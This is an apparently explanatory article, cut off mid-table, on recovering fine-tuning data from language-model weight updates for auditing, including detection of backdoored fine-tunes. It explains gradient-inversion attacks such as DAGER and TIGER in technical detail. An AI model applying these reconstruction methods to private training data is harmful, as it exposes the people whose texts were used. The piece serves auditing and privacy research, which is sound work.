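# How much of a fine-tuning dataset can auditors recover from the weight update?

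## What does an auditor hold, and what counts as recovering the data?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which its developers set by training it on a great deal of text. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of chosen texts, so that it picks up a task or a style. A bank might fine-tune a model on old customer chats. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight update, written ΔW. The update depends on the fine-tuning texts, and researchers in privacy and AI safety have asked how much of those texts someone can recover from it.

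Safety auditors, who check a model for hidden or harmful behaviour, have reason to recover its training data because they often lack it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the download history of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without the data, an auditor cannot look for examples that teach something dangerous or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger.

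A large model's weights have enough space to store a fine-tuning dataset. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, while a fine-tuning set of thousands or even millions of examples may fit into one gigabyte. This does not show whether the data survive in the weights in a form that anyone can read.

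### How text turns into a weight update

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The length of that vector is the hidden dimension, d. It is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 2-7B.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights, and mixes in information from other tokens in the text. This mixing is called attention. Two of the matrices involved will come up repeatedly. Roughly, the query matrix helps determine which other tokens matter for the current token, and the value matrix determines what information it receives from them.

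Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that really came next and boils the errors down to one number, the loss. From the loss, the training program computes the gradient, G. For each weight, G gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and so it fixes the direction and size of the change that would improve the predictions. Programs rarely do this for one example at a time. They take a batch of, say, 16 examples, combine the gradients and move all the weights once. That is one training step. In the plainest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the step is

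W_new = W_old − η × G

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer picks. The next batch then produces its own gradient, at slightly different weights. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. After T steps of plain SGD at a constant learning rate, the weight update is the sum of all the moves:

ΔW = −η × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

An auditor who holds ΔW therefore has the total of the training updates but not the individual updates. With plain SGD, that total is a simple sum of gradients, but people who fine-tune language models mostly use a different update rule, or optimiser, called Adam, or its close relative AdamW. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step separately for every weight, so ΔW is no longer a simple sum.

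### What an adapter stores

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and every fine-tune then needs a file as big as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way that has since become very common. Their method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, next to it. For a square matrix with d rows and d columns, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and

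ΔW = (α / r) × BA

where α is a constant, so that α / r is a fixed scale. The pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter, and r is its rank, the number of independent directions the product can contain. However big the grid BA looks, each of its rows is a combination of the r rows of A.

With d = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on the query and value matrices alone.

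At the start of training, A contains random values and B contains only zeros, so their product is zero. The model therefore behaves exactly like the base model until the first step.

### The federated observer and the auditor

Most of what researchers know about recovering data from updates comes from federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting any of it. A central server sends the current model to phones, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update. The server averages the updates into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

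What a client sends depends on the protocol. Under FedSGD, it computes one gradient over its local data and sends it. Under FedAvg, it takes several local training steps and then sends the total change in its weights, which considerably reduces the number of communication rounds. For example, a client that trains on 600 examples for 20 epochs in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before sending its update.

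McMahan and colleagues presented this as a gain for privacy, arguing that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it and will generally hold much less. But they conceded in a footnote that gradients can be quite revealing. If a model works from simple word counts, for example, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has entered. They expected larger networks to be harder to attack but did not rule out attacks. Researchers later developed such attacks, known as gradient inversion, which reconstruct training data from a gradient or from the weight update of a short training run.

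The usual attacker in this literature is an honest-but-curious observer, typically whoever runs the server, who sees the updates but cannot alter the model or the training. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the full base model and the victim's gradients in every round. *GUIDE* (2025), an attack on image models, assumes that the server's operator also knows the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of training examples, which the server needs anyway to weight its average. In that setting, the attacker does not know the order of the batches or the state of the model between the first step and the last.

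An auditor who knows this much can recover the gradient from one step of plain SGD by dividing the client's update by −η. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, checked this on a small image model and found no difference between the gradient computed from the update and the one recorded on the client. They warn that this fails once a client takes several steps or uses Adam. Their ordinary training rounds used a full epoch of Adam, but they switched to a single SGD step for the privacy experiments. Xia and colleagues allow several steps, but they still assume plain SGD at a constant learning rate and an attacker who already has the correct image labels. Results on gradient inversion often come from conditions that are easier for the attacker than real training would be.

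The auditor starts work after training is over. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a team must decide whether to trust new weights that come from a contractor hired to fine-tune a model, a public download site, or a supplier that sends regular updates. The team has the base weights, the fine-tuned weights and a few sentences about what the update is supposed to do. It could not observe the individual rounds of training, so it sees all the training steps combined into one ΔW.

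The files include few details of how the adapter was trained. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the documentation for a library that many developers use to make adapters, a saved adapter consists of the trained matrices, a configuration file and a short model card. The example configuration for a LoRA adapter lists the base model, the rank, α and the names of the adapted matrices, but not the dataset, the optimiser, the learning rate or the number of steps. A developer can describe these in the model card, but the adapter loads without one.

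The auditor usually lacks the starting values of A too. The configuration records whether the adapter was initialized in the standard way, but not the random values A was given. The auditor therefore knows how much B has changed, since it began at zero, but not how much A has changed. The whole weight update can still be computed, because BA was zero at the start and the update is therefore the scaled product of the final matrices. Some developers merge the adapter into the base weights before they release the model. Subtracting the original base weights then still gives ΔW (apart from rounding), but not the particular A and B, because many pairs of matrices have the same product.

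Even research that adopts the auditor's position tends to assume slightly more information than this. Morris and colleagues use a model's base and final weights and none of its data, but they assume that the optimiser and the number of training steps are known. That may be reasonable for a well-documented release from a large company, but it seems optimistic for an anonymous upload.

But the auditor has a model that has finished training, and as much time as needed to examine it. The auditor can ask the base and fine-tuned models any question and compare their answers, or compute the base model's gradient on any candidate text and check whether it points the same way as ΔW. With enough computing power, the auditor can also fine-tune the base model on harmless data, as Bulut does, to see what an ordinary update looks like. A federated observer could do all of this too, but would see less,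 because one short round of training usually changes a model's answers very little.

### Levels of recovery

"Recovering the data" can mean anything from reading the training set to learning that something in it is probably bad. An auditor will often be content with less than the text, so it helps to distinguish the possible results.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
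| Verbatim text | The actual training examples | Reading the dataset, and finding harmful examples and any trigger in them |
| Set of tokens | The words that occurred, without their order | Searching for telltale names, technical terms or an odd trigger word |
| Similar data | Other texts that would train much the same model | Judging the subject and task, and training a stand-in model for tests |
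| Mixture and size | The share of each kind of data, and the rough number of examples | Checking the developer's account of the dataset |
| Topic or behaviour | A description of what the fine-tune taught | Comparing it with the stated purpose, and choosing what to test |
| Yes-or-no flag | A verdict that the update probably contains something harmful | Holding the model back, or sending it for closer inspection |

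Most work on gradient inversion aims for verbatim recovery. *DAGER* (2024), an attack that recovers whole batches of text under favourable conditions, first identifies which tokens were in the batch and then assembles them into sentences. Chen and colleagues proceed in the same order and call the intermediate result a "word bag". Morris and colleagues aim instead for similar data, meaning texts that are as effective for fine-tuning as the originals but need not share any sentences with them.

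An auditor who had the text could work out nearly everything else in the table, including the number of examples and their topics, but having the other items wouldn't give them the text. Similar data could give a fair picture of what a fine-tune was for and still miss a backdoor if only a handful of examples planted it and none of the substitute texts contains the trigger. A flag can be correct without giving the auditor any idea of what to look for.

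Auditors can also easily mistake one level of recovery for another. Perifanis and Pavlidis let a client train on five hand-drawn sketches and then searched for images that would produce the same gradient in the model's last layer. The search reduced the mismatch between the two gradients from 10.86 to 0.0156, and the resulting pictures were typical examples of the right classes. But where the search produced a neat triangle, the client's "triangle" had been a single diagonal stroke. Pixel by pixel, every reconstruction was further from the private drawing than a blank canvas would have been. The search had recovered only the topic of each drawing. Language models can easily produce plausible examples of a topic, so the same caution applies to text that merely looks like training data.

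Researchers mostly use ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) to measure how close a recovered text is to the original. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it to grade computer-written summaries by counting the words and word sequences they share with human-written ones. The two versions relevant here are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words, and ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. Both are scored from 0 to 100 (or from 0 to 1).

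The gap between the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores shows how much of the word order was recovered. *DAGER* reports tests of an older attack, TAG, that tried to recover single sentences from the gradients of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. On one dataset, TAG scored 78.9 on ROUGE-1 and 10.3 on ROUGE-2. It recovered most of the words but almost none of their order, so the result was closer to a set of tokens than to verbatim text.

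Even ROUGE-2 is a rough guide. If the original is "the dog bit the man" and the reconstruction is "the man bit the dog", ROUGE-1 is perfect and ROUGE-2 is still 75, since three of the four word pairs match. The score also counts every word equally, though some words matter more to an auditor. One of the backdoors Bulut tests changes a single character in the hostname that generated code contacts. A reconstruction could get that character wrong throughout a long dataset and still score almost as high on ROUGE.

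### The example adapter

How much any of these methods can recover depends on quantities such as the batch size and the rank. We illustrate this with the example adapter, an imagined fine-tune with the following specification.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Base model | Hidden dimension 4,096, 32 layers |
| Adapted matrices | Query and value in every layer: 64 square matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096 |
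| Rank | 16 |
| Trained numbers | About 8.4 million |
| Dataset | 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each |
| Batch | 16 examples |
| Length of training | Three epochs of 625 steps, so 1,875 steps |
| Optimiser | Adam |

The base model has the shape of Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 (*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, 2025). The training recipe is ordinary. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also used three epochs and AdamW, though with batches of 8, to train adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers.

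Rank 16 is typical as well. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) includes a November 2026 census of public adapters for seven popular base models. The median rank was 16, and 40.8% of the adapters had exactly that rank. The example adapter's choice of matrices is less typical. Only 9.5% of the adapters in the census changed the query and value matrices alone, while 75.4% changed all seven main matrices in each layer. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports similar figures for nearly 1,000 public adapters. Rank 16 was the most common, just ahead of rank 8, and 91 adapters changed only query and value. The example follows this older, smaller pattern because its matrices are all square and the same size, which keeps the arithmetic short. Most real adapters of the same rank store more numbers.

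## How can a single gradient give away the text behind it?

The example adapter's update combines 1,875 training steps. A single step is much simpler, and attackers can often recover the text of a small batch word for word from its gradient. They can do this because of how matrix multiplication shapes the gradient.

### Each row is a mixture of the inputs

A weight matrix W turns each token's input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. Suppose a batch contains b tokens in total, with input vectors x₁ to x_b. To find the gradient, the training program first computes how fast the loss changes with each entry of each token's output. For token i, these rates form a vector δᵢ, called the output gradient.

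Now take the single weight in row j and column k of W. It multiplies the k-th entry of every input and adds the result to the j-th entry of the output. If the weight grows by a tiny amount, the j-th output of token i grows by that amount times the k-th entry of xᵢ, and the loss changes in proportion to the j-th entry of δᵢ. Adding up these effects over all tokens, for every weight at once, gives

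G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_b x_bᵀ = Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Each term δᵢxᵢᵀ is a grid whose row j is the vector xᵢ multiplied by the j-th entry of δᵢ. Row j of G is therefore a weighted sum of the input vectors. The identity is exact and holds for any loss function. (*DAGER* multiplies in the opposite order, so its columns correspond to the rows here.)

An attacker who sees G doesn't know the δᵢ, so they can't simply unmix the rows. But they can compute the span of the rows, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Under conditions explained below, every true input lies in this span. The attacker can therefore use the span check, which tests whether a candidate token's vector lies in the span.

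Multiplying G by a constant does not change its span. The check therefore works equally well on the weight update after one step of plain SGD, even if the attacker doesn't know the learning rate.

### A small example

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a batch of two tokens. Their input vectors are x₁ = (1, 0, 2) and x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and their output gradients are δ₁ = (1, −1) and δ₂ = (2, 1). The rows of the gradient are

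row 1 = 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 4)

row 2 = −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1)

The two rows span a plane that contains both inputs, although neither row is itself an input. One third of row 1 minus two thirds of row 2 gives x₁, and one third of row 1 plus one third of row 2 gives x₂. A vector lies in this plane if its third entry equals twice the first plus the second.

The candidate (1, 1, 0) lies about 1.22 away from the plane, so the attacker can rule it out. Its third entry would have to be 3 for it to be on the plane. The candidate (1, 1, 3) passes because it is the sum of x₁ and x₂, although neither token had that vector. The plane contains infinitely many other such mixtures.

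This kind of accident is easy to arrange in three dimensions with small whole numbers, but it is much rarer in a language model. A text of 200 tokens spans at most 200 of the 4,096 dimensions in a model like Llama 2-7B, so a candidate has to satisfy at least 3,896 independent conditions like the one above. A random vector would on average have less than 5% of its squared length inside the span, and *DAGER* includes a proof that the probability of it lying exactly inside the span is zero. Accidents can still happen because real token vectors are not random and computers round their numbers. But the attacker only has to test the tokens in the vocabulary, and a wrong one passes only if its vector is very nearly a mixture of the vectors in the batch.

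The check works only if two conditions hold. First, the output gradients must be linearly independent. If δ₂ had been (2, −2), twice δ₁, the rows would have been (1, 2, 4) and (−1, −2, −4). These rows span only a line, and neither true input lies on it. According to *DAGER*, independence holds in practice as long as the loss depends on every input token.

The second is the rank condition, which requires the batch to contain fewer tokens than the hidden dimension (b < d). G then has rank at most b, so its rows cannot span the whole space. In a layer with three inputs and three outputs, three independent tokens would span the whole space, and every candidate would pass.

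Attacks on images already used the identity. With text, an attacker can test every entry in the vocabulary, but pixels can take almost any values, so there is no short list of candidates for an image. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes how SPEAR, the image attack on which DAGER builds, solves this problem. SPEAR relies on a common type of layer that sets negative values to zero, and uses the pattern of zeros to identify the true inputs.

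### From tokens to sentences

DAGER turns the span check into a full attack with two stages. The first stage finds the tokens, using the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer, though the key or value matrix would also work. The attacker computes a set of perpendicular directions that span the gradient and discards those too weak to distinguish from rounding error. The attacker then measures the distance from each candidate token's vector to the span and accepts the token if the distance is below 0.00001.

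This works because each vector entering the first attention layer depends only on the token and, in some models, its position, so the attacker can compute every possible input in advance. For GPT-2, that means 50,257 tokens at each position. Llama models add position information after the query multiplication, so Llama 2 has only 32,000 candidates, but the check then identifies which tokens occurred but not their positions.

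Some wrong tokens get through at this stage. In one test on GPT-2, the batch held 32 texts with 391 tokens in total, just over half as many as the model's 768 dimensions. The first check cut the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second stage narrowed these to the correct 32.

The second stage uses the gradient of the second attention layer. By then, the first layer has mixed information from other tokens into each token's vector. The attacker runs a possible opening of a text through the first layer and checks whether the resulting vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient. The threshold for this check is looser than in the first stage, at 0.001.

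GPT-2 and the Llama models are decoders, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The third token's vector, for example, is the same whatever the fourth token is. The attacker can therefore confirm the first tokens of a text before guessing the rest.

Suppose the text is "the dog bit the man" and the first stage has found the four words "the", "dog", "bit" and "man". The attacker tries each as the first word, and only "the" passes. The next candidates are "the the", "the dog", "the bit" and "the man", and only "the dog" passes. Building the whole sentence this way takes about 20 checks, although there are 1,024 ways to fill five places with four words. A 200-token text with 100 distinct tokens takes about 20,000 checks, although there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts. If the batch holds several texts, the attacker follows several openings at once.

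BERT is an encoder, so each token's vector depends on the whole text. Changing the last word changes the first word's vector, so the attacker cannot check the opening words on their own and has to test complete sentences. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. DAGER limits the search by recovering the shortest texts first, removing the tokens they used, and considering at most 10 million combinations.

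The attack needs neither the labels nor the lengths of the texts. It also does without the gradient of the embedding table, which stores the starting vector for each token. That gradient would reveal the word list at once, since only the rows of tokens in the batch are non-zero. But as *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) points out, federated fine-tuning usually leaves the embedding table frozen, and so does an adapter on the query and value matrices. (*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes DAGER as relying partly on the embedding gradient, but the original attack doesn't use it.)

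The main tests used gradients from sentence classification, where the model learns to label a whole sentence. The table gives average scores over 100 batches for two of the datasets. CoLA contains short example sentences from linguistics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains somewhat longer extracts from film reviews. Each cell shows ROUGE-1, then ROUGE-2.

| Model and dataset | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts |
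|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 100 / 99.9 |
| BERT, CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 96.5 | 66.8 / 50.1 | 37.1 / 11.4 |

The attack also scored 100 on both datasets when run on Llama 2-7B with batches of 16 texts. In a separate test, it used GPT-2's gradient to recover all of a single 512-token extract from a human rights case.

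GPT-2 and BERT both have a hidden dimension of 768, so the difference between them comes from the search, as the running times show. For 100 batches of film reviews on BERT, the attack took about six minutes with one text per batch and 195 hours with eight. On GPT-2, batches of eight took 3.5 hours.

When GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token, which is how developers usually fine-tune chatbots, the results were just as good as for classification, which is supposed to be the harder setting for the attacker. Scores stayed above 99. The attack systematically missed only the last token of each text, which the model is trained to predict but never receives as input.

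These strong results depend on favourable conditions. The attacker has an exact gradient from one small batch and knows the exact weights at which the client computed it. *DAGER* also tests the attack on very large batches, where it can fail completely, and with LoRA and FedAvg, where it succeeds under certain conditions.

### The older method of matching gradients

Earlier attackers did not test candidates at all. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, treated recovery as a problem of gradual adjustment. The attacker makes up a random "dummy" input and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and measures the squared distance to the real gradient:

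‖G_dummy − G‖²

The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the dummy data to reduce this distance. If the two gradients become nearly equal, the dummy data will hopefully resemble the original data.

This worked very well for images. For text, Zhu and colleagues adjusted the token vectors, then replaced each one with the nearest vector in the vocabulary. They tested this on three sentences from a conference website, using a BERT model with random weights. After 20 rounds of adjustment, one reconstruction contained the phrase "annual conference", and after 30 it was almost complete. The method became very slow when a batch contained several examples. They suspected this was because the examples can appear in any order, which leaves the adjustment with many equally good directions.

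In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that most gradient entries in a pre-trained language model are close to zero, so a few large ones dominate the squared distance. They added the absolute differences to the measure and gave more weight to the early layers. Their attack recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens on CoLA. They also explained that text is harder to recover than images because a slightly dark pixel hardly matters, while a wrong token number produces an unrelated word, and the attacker often wants a single exact name or date.

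Word order was another weakness. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022) point out in *LAMP* that "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can produce very similar gradients. Their attack therefore alternates between adjusting the vectors and rearranging the tokens, using GPT-2 to score how natural each arrangement is. For single CoLA sentences on BERT, the attack raised ROUGE-2 to 51.9, about five times TAG's score, but on the longer film reviews it reached only 16.3.

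Gradual adjustment needs a smooth path from a bad guess to a good one, but there is no such path between two words. The adjusted vectors can settle between tokens, or at a point where swapping two words would help but no small change would. *LAMP*'s rearrangements help, but they are still trial and error. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) adds that the first text attacks depended heavily on their random starting point.

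In *DAGER*'s comparison, LAMP scored 73.3 on ROUGE-1 for single CoLA sentences on GPT-2, but only 8.9 for batches of eight. It could garble even a single sentence, recovering "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night" from "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night". On the film reviews in batches of eight, LAMP took 67.4 hours and DAGER took 3.5. The finite vocabulary makes the span check practical, though it had been an obstacle to gradual adjustment.

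### TIGER and noisy gradients

The fixed threshold is a weakness of the span check. Adding a small random number to every entry of the gradient makes it full rank, so its rows technically span the whole space. The attacker can keep only the strongest directions, but the noise has tilted these slightly. The true inputs now lie near their span rather than in it, so a threshold of 0.00001 rejects them along with everything else.

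Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, use the distance to the span as something to minimise. For each unknown token, the attacker starts from a random vector z, passes it through the first layers of the model, and measures how far the result at each layer lies from the span of that layer's gradient. The quantity to minimise is

loss(z) = Σ over layers l of (distance from z_l / ‖z_l‖ to the span at layer l)²

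where z_l is the vector that reaches layer l. Dividing by its length stops the attack from "succeeding" by shrinking the vector to zero. After the adjustment, the attacker picks the token whose vector points in the most similar direction.

This again uses gradual adjustment, but with an easier target. The attacker no longer has to reproduce the whole gradient or know the labels. On a decoder, the attacker can recover one token at a time, as in DAGER.

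A single layer would not be enough. In the small example above, the distance is zero everywhere in the plane, so the adjustment could stop at (1, 1, 3) or any other point in it. TIGER therefore uses 15 layers, and a false solution has to fit all of them at once. Results improve quickly over the first few layers and level off at around 10 to 15. The attack also makes 500 attempts for each token, of up to 3,000 adjustments each, and keeps the best. The starting vectors follow the statistics of ordinary text at that position. In a test with noise, using completely random starts instead lowered ROUGE-1 on a decoder from 54.9 to 24.3.

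When the gradient comes from a batch, the opening token of every text in it is an equally good solution, so the attack could find the same one repeatedly. To prevent this, Kalikman and colleagues add a penalty for overlap with openings already found. Without the penalty, ROUGE-1 in the same test fell from 54.9 to 32.0.

On encoders, the attacker has to adjust all the tokens in the batch together, and whole reconstructed texts can end up as copies of each other. To counter this, the attacker requires the recovered vectors to lie in the span of the gradient and to be varied enough to cover it. When Kalikman and colleagues removed the second requirement, ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions were versions of the same text.

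Tests of the decoder attack used Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table shows ROUGE-1 at different noise levels, where σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers added to the gradient.

| Noise σ | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
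| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

The paper's main result, a ROUGE-1 above 70 at the highest noise level, holds only for a single text. With two texts, the score fell to 38.1. These texts are also very short. At half the noise of the table's third row, ROUGE-1 was 91.2 for a single text of 128 tokens but 39.7 for eight texts of 16 tokens, which have the same total length.

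The zeros for DAGER probably make the contrast look sharper than it is. Kalikman and colleagues kept DAGER's original first-layer threshold of 0.00001, which is as small as the weakest noise they added. *DAGER* includes a variant for noisy gradients that averages the distance over several layers, and it scored 74.0 on single film reviews at σ = 0.00001 and 20.7 at 0.0001. These scores are well above zero, though they aren't directly comparable because that test used GPT-2. In 2022, Balunović and colleagues also recovered much of the text of single short sentences from noisy BERT gradients. The abstract's claim that TIGER's reconstructions are the first to succeed under this kind of defence therefore seems exaggerated.

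A defender could also add more noise than these tests did. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on noisy gradients, its accuracy on a question-answering task barely fell until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tried the attack. They also left out clipping, the part of differential privacy that limits how much any one example can contribute to the gradient. Differential privacy is the standard method for training with a formal privacy guarantee. The results show that a little noise does not protect a single text well, but they don't show that proper differential privacy fails.

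Auditors are more likely to face rounding than deliberate noise, because developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers. When Kalikman and colleagues tested a 16-bit format on batches of four texts, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score on the decoder fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. However, *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision, so the outcome may depend on which numbers are rounded and how the attacker sets the thresholds.

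The improvement on encoders is larger. With 16 texts of 16 tokens each on EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-weight encoder, TIGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. An auditor would still get much of the word order wrong, however. For a single text of 256 tokens, TIGER scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Even the weakest noise removed most of TIGER's advantage. With 16 texts, TIGER then scored 22.3 and LAMP 22.9.

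Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, make the check less strict in another way. They found that when several texts share a gradient, DAGER often merges those with similar openings. Their attack ranks tokens by their distance to the span, among other clues, instead of passing or failing each one. It then assembles many candidate sentences with the help of a language model, computes the gradient each would produce, and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the real one. This is gradient matching again, but the attacker chooses among finished sentences instead of gradually adjusting words.

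TIGER is still limited by the rank condition. Once the token vectors in a batch span all d dimensions, every candidate is at distance zero from the span, so minimising that distance cannot distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.

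## How does the size of the batch limit recovery?

The span check depends on the number of independent token vectors in a batch, although developers usually describe a batch by its number of examples. Each token adds at most one dimension to the span of the gradient's rows. Once the span has all d dimensions, every token in the vocabulary passes the check.

### A third token fills the space

In the earlier example, the inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) spanned a plane, and the attacker could rule out the candidate (1, 1, 0). Suppose that (1, 1, 0) really is in the batch, as a third token. The layer also needs a third output, because two rows can never span more than a plane. If the output gradients are δ₁ = (1, −1, 0), δ₂ = (2, 1, 1) and δ₃ = (0, 1, 1), the rows of the gradient are

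row 1 = 1 × (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) + 0 × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 4)

row 2 = −1 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (0, 2, −1)

row 3 = 0 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 1)

These rows span all three dimensions, so every vector now passes. The candidate (1, 1, 0) should pass, but (0, 0, 1) also passes even though it was never in the batch. It would have failed before because it lies 0.41 from the old plane, but it now equals one third of row 1 minus one third of row 3.

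If the third token had been (1, 1, 3) instead, the check would still work. That vector is the sum of the first two inputs, so the batch would contain only two independent vectors, and every row would stay in the plane they span.

Repeated words have the same effect in a real model. In Llama models, the vector entering the first attention layer depends only on the token, so fifty occurrences of "the" together add one dimension. By the second layer, each vector also depends on the preceding words, so each occurrence usually adds its own dimension, except when examples begin with the same text. If 16 examples all start with the same 50-token instruction, those 800 tokens produce only 50 different vectors.

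The directions also differ greatly in strength. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examines the gradients at the output of Pythia-1B, a small open language model. Fewer than 1,000 directions account for 70% of the gradients' size, but reaching 99.9% takes up to 30,000 directions in a batch of 500,000 tokens. If the query gradient is similarly uneven, some of the directions an attacker needs will be weak and easily lost to rounding.

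### Where DAGER fails

*DAGER* includes tests on batches of up to 128 texts. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for three datasets whose texts differ in typical length: 4 to 9 words for CoLA, 4 to 13 for SST-2 (another set of film-review extracts) and 10 to 27 for Rotten Tomatoes.

| Model and hidden dimension | Dataset | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 768 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
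| GPT-2, 768 | SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, 768 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, 1,280 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 0 |
| Llama 2-7B, 4,096 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2-7B, 4,096 | SST-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Llama 2-7B, 4,096 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

The failures track the total number of tokens in the batch. On GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the attack recovers all of 64 CoLA sentences, which total at most 576 words at typical lengths. It recovers almost nothing from 64 Rotten Tomatoes extracts, which total about 1,200 words if their average length is in the middle of the range. (Token counts are somewhat higher than word counts because software splits some words into pieces.) On GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 dimensions, the attack's score for 64 extracts is in between. With 128 extracts, the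 total would reach 1,280 words even at ten words each.

The tests probably never reached the limit on how much text can be recovered from a Llama 2-7B gradient, since 128 film-review extracts of typical length have at most about 3,500 words. More text can therefore be recovered per gradient from a wider model, but the search becomes slow. The attack took 523 hours to process 100 batches of this size, or more than five hours each.

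When a gradient is full rank, DAGER discards the 20 weakest directions, leaving 748 for GPT-2. This restores 20 conditions for rejecting wrong candidates, but the true tokens no longer satisfy them exactly. Without this step, the score for 128 CoLA sentences would be zero instead of 30.3, and the score for 64 SST-2 texts would be 75.0 instead of 92.9. The paper's conclusion that the attack weakens only gradually as the number of tokens grows fits the CoLA results, but on Rotten Tomatoes, doubling the batch once cut GPT-2's score from 98.0 to 2.8.

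### Recovery beyond the limit

The span check fails when the gradient is full-rank, but the gradient may still contain enough information to identify the text. The gradient of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, far more than the 10,000 vocabulary items in a batch of 10,000 tokens. An attacker can propose whole sentences and test whether their gradients add up to the batch's gradient.

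However, attacks that compare whole gradients get worse as batches grow. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* tests one such attack on batches of 1 to 32 texts. The attack recovered up to 92.9% of the data, but it generally performed worse on larger batches because their gradients average over more texts.

Li and Li tried larger amounts of text with GPT-J-6B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. They used film reviews of up to 512 tokens, so sixteen reviews can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit of 4,096. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores.

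| Attack | 4 reviews | 8 reviews | 16 reviews |
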